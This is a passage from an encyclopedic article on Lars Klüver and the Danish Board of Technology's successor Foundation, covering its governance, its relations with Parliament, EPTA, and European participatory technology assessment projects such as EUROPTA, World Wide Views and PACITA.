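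On paper, the Foundation was more independent of the government than the Board had been, because the new statutes gave the research minister no say in who sat on the governing board. In the first draft, the representatives would choose three of the six or seven members, the staff up to two, and EPTA one, and these members would choose one more as chair. A later draft from Fonden Teknologirådet (2012) cut the representatives' share to two and let the sitting board fill more of the seats, which made the board less answerable to outsiders. Both drafts barred any money from returning to the founder.

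Customers now posed the greater danger to the Foundation's independence. It promised clear rules to keep projects independent of whoever paid for them, and was prepared to place some kinds of business in separate companies. Such rules can protect a study's findings, but they do not help with the choice of subject. The Board had warned in January 2012 that its ability to start advisory projects on its own initiative with public money was the main thing at stake. The Foundation later told the two members of Parliament that its projects followed the priorities of EU programmes and charitable foundations, and so were not focused enough on what politicians could use.

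Under rules that Fonden Teknologirådet (2013) adopted in March of that year, the representatives were to act as a forum for the governing board, elect some of its members, and help raise money for the foundation's work. By June 2013 there were 38 representatives, from a wide range of organisations.

The change defined Klüver's post more clearly. The statutes put the director in charge of daily management and let him attend the governing board's meetings without a vote. He could legally bind the Foundation together with the chair or vice-chair. The governing board could give him instructions and dismiss him.

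### The tie to Parliament

The committee welcomed the Foundation in its April report and looked forward to working with it, on condition that this did not commit Parliament to any particular expense. Østergaard took the same position for the government. He said Parliament could buy conferences and studies under the ordinary rules for public purchasing, but a fixed grant would defeat the purpose of the closure. He left it to Parliament to decide whether to give the Foundation a special role.

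Klüver, Toft and Severinsen asked for more in their letter of 25 May. They wanted to keep the Foundation from becoming a pure consultancy, and reminded the committee that the Board had arranged more than 60 hearings for parliamentary committees. They suggested a cooperation agreement with a contract for results, or an open tender on the German model, in which an institute wins the job of serving parliament for a period of years. They also suggested that Parliament could have seats on the Foundation's boards. They proposed funding through a research programme or a line in the annual Finance Act, and said that the transitional funds would not pay for any services to Parliament.

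The committee chose a much looser arrangement on 4 September, in Folketinget's *Beretning om en midlertidig ramme for et samarbejde med Fonden Teknologirådet* (2012). Parliament's two electoral groups would each send one member to the board of representatives for 2012 and 2013, mainly so that Denmark could stay in EPTA. A committee that wanted the Foundation's help with a project could apply to Parliament for funding.

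Per Clausen of the Red–Green Alliance and Jens Henrik Thulesen Dahl of the Danish People's Party, from opposite ends of Danish politics, took the two seats on the foundation's board of representatives. Parliament did not want a seat on the governing board. In *To MF'er udpeget til Fonden Teknologirådets repræsentantskab*, Frandsen (2012) quotes Klüver as explaining that the first statutes had left a place open there for a member of Parliament, but the authorities would not accept a vacant seat, so he had removed it. Klüver asked to hear quickly if this was a problem, and the committee secretariat confirmed that it was not.

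Clausen and Thulesen Dahl met Klüver and Severinsen three times and then reported that the arrangement had failed. Parliament had no fund its committees could apply to, the committees' own budgets were too small, and there was no procedure for commissioning a project. The Foundation had realised this early and looked for work elsewhere to survive. The two members recommended a rolling three-year agreement between Parliament, the government and the Foundation, revised every year, with contracts from several ministries. Their account of the Foundation's difficulties relied heavily on what its own leaders told them, but they were well placed to judge Parliament's own budgets and procedures.

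The committee published their note on 1 April 2014 but did not adopt the plan. It said it wanted to outline possible forms of cooperation, secure the Foundation's membership of EPTA and encourage joint work with ministries, without obliging the government to take part. Full membership of EPTA required a working relationship with Parliament and a funded programme of technology assessment. The Foundation has been an associate member since 2017, according to *Denmark*, EPTA's current country page.

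### Klüver's successors and Democracy X

Klüver was still director when Clausen and Thulesen Dahl wrote their note, but he had left by the time the Foundation announced a merger with DeltagerDanmark (ParticipationDenmark), an organisation founded in 2016 that works on climate and local communities. The undated announcement, the Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations*, is probably from 2022, since it gives the first quarter of 2023 as the target for completing the merger. Rune Baastrup, a sociologist and co-founder of DeltagerDanmark, had already started work as director of the combined organisation. Bjørn Bedsted, who had been acting director of the Foundation, would be his deputy.

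Bedsted therefore succeeded Klüver temporarily, before Baastrup took over permanently. The Danish Board of Technology's staff profile *Bjørn Bedsted* describes him as acting director and lists the Conference on the Future of Europe and the Global Assembly on climate among his recent work. Both began their citizens' meetings in 2021, so if the whole profile was written at one time, Klüver stepped down in 2021 or 2022. The exact date and the reason are unknown.

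Klüver's profile at the Danish Board of Technology calls him director in the main text, but a line below it calls him a former director "now employed as a Senior Advisor". The main text must be older, since Baastrup was director by the time of the merger.

According to EPTA, the Foundation completed its merger with DeltagerDanmark in 2023 and became Democracy X in 2024. Legally it remained the same body, and DeltagerDanmark's staff and assets moved into it. It expected to have 65 employees after the merger, about four times as many as in Klüver's early years there. His profile is good evidence that he stayed on as an adviser after giving up the director's post, but because it still uses the old name, it is weaker evidence that he holds the same position at Democracy X today.

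## European networks and international projects

The EU projects that kept the Foundation going after 2012 depended on the Board's long-standing partners. Five organisations had worked with the Board on a European project in 1998, and four of them joined a much larger project that Klüver was coordinating when the Board closed as a public body. Many of these partners also met in EPTA, the network of bodies that advise parliaments on technology.

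### How EPTA works

EPTA began formally in 1990 under the patronage of Enrique Barón Crespo, then President of the European Parliament. According to EPTA's *Organisational rules*, a council steers the network and decides who may join. The council consists of members of parliament or representatives of the member organisations' advisory boards. The organisations' directors meet separately. Each year a different member organisation, rather than a person, holds the presidency. It coordinates the network and hosts the annual conference, the council meeting and the directors' meeting.

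A full member of EPTA must operate in Europe, do technology assessment or something close to it, serve a parliament, and have its own budget and secretariat. Associates take part in all activities but cannot vote in the council. EPTA's *Associate Members* lists 14 full members and ten associates, including bodies in Chile, Japan and Korea.

Any three members can start a joint project if they leave it open to the others. The members' boards examine the proposal, and the directors or the council decide on it. Only the participating organisations are responsible for the result, so a joint report does not commit the whole network to its conclusions.

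### The Danish presidency of 2010

The Board held the presidency in 2010, while Klüver was its director. *EPTA-Netzwerk* (2010), a report in TAB-Brief, the newsletter of the German parliament's technology assessment office, describes the network directors' meeting in Copenhagen in mid-May. The directors discussed the network's growing project database and set up a small group to improve the English Wikipedia's thin coverage of their field. They also visited a national energy laboratory, rowing part of the way in a replica Viking ship.

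The guests included the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. It had taken up technology assessment in the spirit of the Office of Technology Assessment, though on a smaller scale. The directors welcomed having a competent American counterpart again and left the decision on associate membership to the council's autumn meeting. EPTA (2011) wrote in an open letter that the council had admitted the GAO that year. EPTA called it a member in the letter, but the GAO is an associate without a vote.

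On 3 November the Board hosted the annual conference, "Routes to Sustainable Transport", in the Danish parliament building. EPTA members had written a joint report on the subject. The talks covered second-generation biofuels, the economics behind the Danish climate commission's work, and the transport corridor across the Øresund between Denmark and Sweden.

Both EPTA and TAB-Brief name the Board as host and do not mention Klüver. As the Board's director, he was presumably responsible for the arrangements and sat with the other directors in May. The GAO joined during the Danish year, but the network's council admits new members, so he could not have brought this about alone.

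### The open letter of 2011

On 18 November 2011, three days after the Danish parties agreed to end the Board's grant, 11 people from ten EPTA organisations wrote to Mogens Lykketoft, the Speaker of the Danish Parliament. They were "very surprised" and asked Parliament to reconsider. They wrote that the Board had a leading role in parliamentary technology assessment and that many countries looked to Denmark for inspiration. They praised the consensus conference and World Wide Views, and noted that the International Association for Public Participation had given the Board its Jim Creighton Award in 2010.

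Ulla Burchardt, who chaired the German parliament's committee on research and technology assessment, wrote to Lykketoft on the same day. Her letter, *Planned Closure of the Danish Board of Technology* (Burchardt, 2011), used much of the same wording and said she had "learned" of the Board's leading role. It added political weight but was hardly a separate assessment of the Board's work.

The directors knew that work well, but they also had an interest in its survival. The Board was leading PACITA, a project to spread technology assessment to more European countries. Three of the signatories, Michael Nentwich of Austria, Robby Berloznik of Flanders and Sergio Bellucci of Switzerland, are listed as their institutions' contacts for the project in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, so the closure threatened work their own institutions were paid for. The award is somewhat better evidence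 of the Board's standing because it came from outside the network. None of this praise mentioned Klüver by name.

### EUROPTA

The Council of Europe biography lists Klüver as coordinator of seven projects: EUROPTA, CIVISTI, DESSI, PACITA, Engage2020, CIMULACT and ECO2. Sources from PACITA and Engage2020 also name him as their coordinator. The evidence for EUROPTA is less direct. *The Rathenau Institute's approach to participatory TA* (van Est, 2000) cites the project's report with Klüver as first author. EPTA staff discussed the lessons of CIVISTI and other joint projects in Berlin in May 2010 to help plan better international bids.

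EUROPTA (European Participatory Technology Assessment) grew out of discussions within EPTA, according to EPTA's *Documents / Downloads*. It ran from March 1998 to December 1999 with partial funding from the European Commission. Organisations from Denmark, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland compared 16 cases, at least two from each country, to learn what happens when people other than experts and policy-makers take part in an assessment. The methods included consensus conferences, scenario workshops, a voting conference and the Delphi method, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions.

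Fritz Gloede, who worked at the German partner institute, described how they made such different cases comparable. According to Gloede (2000), in *Partizipative Technikfolgenabschätzung und technikpolitische Entscheidung*, the team started from two problems that new technology creates for governments, uncertainty and inequality, and looked for both in three places:

| | Uncertainty | Inequality |
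|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Scientific findings look increasingly provisional | Some disciplines' views count for more than others |
| Values | Shared standards that once helped people agree have weakened | Competing values and interests need reconciling |
| Action | Nobody can be sure how the others will behave | Some groups have far more influence on decisions |

The scheme helps explain why supporters of participation can disagree about what it is for. Someone worried about gaps in knowledge wants better-informed decisions, while someone worried about unequal influence wants more democracy. If both join the same citizens' meeting, they may judge its outcome by different standards.

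For each case the team examined the society and the history of the controversy, then the organisation running the exercise, and finally the exercise itself. The cases included at least one consensus conference or similar citizens' forum from every country, so that the team could see how much national political culture mattered. Most of the cases turned out to concern gene technology. Gloede took this as a warning that technologies that cause little controversy attract few assessments and even less public participation, although their social and environmental effects may be just as serious.

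EUROPTA's main political finding was that participation showed no potential to change who holds power in a representative democracy, as some supporters had hoped and opponents had feared. Participation mainly helped state institutions and citizens communicate. The team therefore advised organisers to promise little more than better knowledge and communication. It also recommended that the organisations doing this work be independent and professional, and that they use methods others had already tested.

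Gloede also reported that participatory methods had generally been introduced quite successfully despite the differences between countries, and that consensus conferences had spread as far as Canada and Korea. This assessment calls for some caution, because most of the partners ran such exercises themselves and, lacking time and money, relied mainly on existing accounts of the cases. The finding about power is more persuasive, because organisations that made their living from participation had little reason to play down its effects. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *EUROPTA Project*, the project's results came out in 2002 as a book, *Participatory Technology Assessment: European Perspectives*.

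### World Wide Views

A consensus conference ends with a joint statement, which is hard to produce across dozens of languages. World Wide Views replaced the statement with voting. Citizens meet in their own countries on the same day, receive the same information, discuss it and vote on the same questions, so that the organisers can compare the answers.

More than 80 countries have taken part, according to the Council of Europe biography. The EPTA directors credited the Board with pioneering the method, which is consistent with Klüver having started it.

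The first round, in 2009, was about global warming. More than 4,000 citizens discussed the main issues in the UN climate negotiations (Barland, 2015, *Actively engaged*). According to CORDIS's description of PACITA, the Danish coordinator had already run a global citizen consultation with 55 partners in 38 countries. This was almost certainly the 2009 round, which would mean an average of just over 100 people per country. A round on biodiversity followed in 2012, and one on climate and energy was planned for June 2015.

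According to Barland, the results of this kind of consultation are well suited to setting the conditions under which research should take place, but other methods are better for defining a particular project or involving people directly in the research.

By October 2012 the Foundation expected international work to become one of its main fields. In its contribution to the EPTA comparative table, it argued that technology and its regulation were becoming international faster than technology assessment was, and cited World Wide Views and PACITA as first steps towards catching up. Another reason for the international work was falling demand from the Danish parliament.

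### PACITA

PACITA stands for Parliaments and Civil Society in Technology Assessment. EPTA members had already applied for EU funding when the directors discussed the project in Copenhagen in May 2010, so it took shape during the Danish presidency. It ran for four years, from 2011 to 2015, with 15 partners.

CORDIS lists Klüver as the administrative contact for PACITA's coordinating organisation, and the programme of the project's Berlin conference, published by PACITA (2015), calls him "Coordinator of PACITA". He also wrote the foreword to the proceedings of its Prague conference, published by PACITA (2014). The first issue of the project's magazine, Volta (2011), lists him on its advisory board, and he was still a member when the fourth issue came out in April 2013.

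The EPTA directors put PACITA's budget at €5.4 million. The EU contributions listed in CORDIS total about €4.4 million, and the partners' own share of the costs may account for the difference. About €870,000 went to Denmark, or roughly 6.5 million kroner over four years. The public Board received a fifth of this before it closed, and the Foundation received the rest. PACITA was useful income for the Foundation, but far from enough to sustain it.

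The work included describing how existing organisations operated. *TA Practices in Europe*, a comparison by Ganzevles and van Est, was one result and remains one of the fullest accounts of the Danish system. However, the Danish organisation led the project behind it, with Klüver as coordinator, so it is not an independent account of either.

CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes the rest of the programme. The partners held two summer schools for politicians, officials and researchers, and four training courses for about 30 practitioners each. Their conferences drew 250 registered participants in Prague in 2013 and 350 in Berlin in 2015. Members of European parliaments debated technology assessment in the Danish parliament in June 2012, the month Denmark abolished its own public technology assessment body, and in Lisbon in April 2014.

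Three trial projects were meant to show newcomers what technology assessment looks like in practice. One, on the use of genetic information in public health, relied on experts. A panel of politicians chose the policy questions, four groups of experts wrote reports on them, and the organisers condensed the reports into a policy brief. The politicians then questioned experts about the brief at a hearing in Lisbon in January 2014. Another brought together people with a stake in elderly care for workshops in ten countries on the use of technology in care services.

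The partners used the World Wide Views format on a European scale for the citizens' project, which was about sustainable consumption. On 25 October 2014, 1,035 people in 11 countries spent the day discussing the subject and voting. They wanted ambitious policies and did not think the market should be left to deal with the problem alone. For their own shopping, however, they mostly preferred financial incentives and information to more intrusive measures.

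These results are more useful for gauging the general direction of opinion than for comparing countries. Countries had about 94 participants on average, so even with perfectly random samples, a national result of 50 per cent would have had a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. People who have spent a day with information material may also answer differently from the general public.

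### The seven countries without technology assessment bodies

PACITA's most ambitious aim was to establish technology assessment where it did not yet exist. Between February 2012 and March 2013, researchers studied six countries and the Belgian region of Wallonia. A local team and an experienced partner worked together on each. They read documents and held interviews and discussions with people in research policy. They also tried to start a national debate, so they were intervening in the situation they studied.

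Hennen, Nierling and Mosoni-Fried (2016), in *Expanding the TA Landscape*, compare the results with Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s. Parliaments there had set up technology assessment when research systems were well funded and the public was arguing about technology. Several of the seven had neither well-funded research nor a public debate of this kind. In 2010 Bulgaria spent 0.6 per cent of its national income on research and Lithuania 0.8 per cent, against an EU average of 2 per cent. Governments wanted advice on making their economies competitive and could see critical studies of new technologies as a luxury.

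| Country or region | Situation during PACITA | Current status in EPTA |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Ministries relied mostly on their own staff for scientific advice | Not listed |
| Czech Republic | A central research council had almost taken over the role of a ministry | Not listed |
| Hungary | Every government reorganised research policy at least once a term | Not listed |
| Ireland | Well-developed scientific advice, but no technology assessment body | Not listed |
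| Lithuania | Reforms of research policy lacked continuity | Associate |
| Portugal | Some debate in parliament and at universities | Associate |
| Wallonia | Years of debate without a result | Associate |

The same weaknesses also created an opportunity for technology assessment. People in all seven places complained that decisions lacked transparency, and Hennen and colleagues thought an independent body could help by getting politicians, researchers and the public to talk to each other. They judged the project successful everywhere because the relevant people had joined the debate and thought about what technology assessment could do for them, which is a much lower standard than creating a new institution.

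By April 2015 none of the seven had a technology assessment body. Klüver acknowledged this in an interview, van Kasteren's *It's not just the science* (2015), and said it would have been "pretty naive" to expect any within four years. He partly blamed the financial crisis, since governments cutting public spending were unlikely to found new bodies. He thought Portugal and Wallonia were very close to having one. The interview appeared in the project's own magazine, so the interviewer did not press him very hard, but his forecast for these two was nearly right.

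EPTA announced in *New associate members*, probably at the start of 2016, that Wallonia had joined through SPIRAL, a research unit at the University of Liège with good contacts in the regional parliament. The university had been a PACITA partner, so EPTA was recognizing an existing group rather than a new parliamentary office.

In Portugal, the parliament itself appointed a rapporteur, who proposed a model for parliamentary technology assessment in 2012 with input from Almeida, PACITA's Portuguese partner. *Parliamentary TA in Portugal* compares this model with a rival one from a Portuguese network called GrEAT. The body that eventually joined EPTA was an observatory of technology assessment, according to EPTA's *A warm welcome to Portugal and Chile!*. PACITA clearly contributed to the Portuguese debate, but the debate began before the project's study.

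An older EPTA list of associates includes the other two but not Lithuania, so Lithuania joined later, and the link to PACITA is weaker. Denmark and three of the places it had set out to help are now all associates.

### Klüver's case for a broader approach

The experience changed how Klüver described his field. He told van Kasteren that he was surprised at first when partners in the newer EU states looked beyond parliaments, some of which were not yet well established. He came to think that "policy-oriented" technology assessment was a better name for the older organisations' work too, because parliaments used the results to control governments, but governments also used them to develop policy.

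His own organisation had just lost its place beside a parliament, a loss he called a "political traffic accident". He concluded that technology assessment needs a secure institutional base because it deals with controversial subjects and gets tossed between science and politics. This conclusion is in some tension with the broader approach, because a body that serves all policymakers may find more customers, but none of them has a particular duty to keep it going.

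Klüver edited the PACITA project's book with Rasmus Øjvind Nielsen and Marie Louise Jørgensen. In its *Introduction*, Nielsen and Klüver propose a European network that would supplement existing institutions and help national parliaments make use of knowledge and public participation. Klüver also wanted a second PACITA project, with the aim of establishing a technology assessment body in every European country. He argued that shared fact-finding would save money without making the studies less thorough.

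He was more worried by the call for "evidence-based" policy, which he saw as a fundamental threat to the field. He preferred "knowledge-based" policy, which also takes account of people's experience and values. He gave the example of vaccination. He was convinced of its benefits and thought its risks small and certainly not decisive, but he believed that health authorities had communicated those risks badly and provoked an overreaction. He mentioned a measles outbreak in Germany at the time. The example supports his point that a policy needs public acceptance as well as sound science, but he gave no evidence that poor communication caused the outbreak. PACITA's final report lists "evidence-based policy-making" among the project's objectives.

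At the same time, Klüver was coordinating Engage2020, which applied this thinking to research funding. The European Commission had adopted the idea of responsible research and innovation, under which the public and other groups help decide what research is for. Klüver considered technology assessment the core of this idea and feared that the new label would make the older field less visible. The project was to produce a database of more than 50 methods for involving the public. In January 2015 more than 100 representatives of the Commission attended a training workshop in Brussels, which Klüver called "a real milestone".

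According to the interview, Klüver was born in Copenhagen in 1955 and has a diploma from a Danish course in public leadership.
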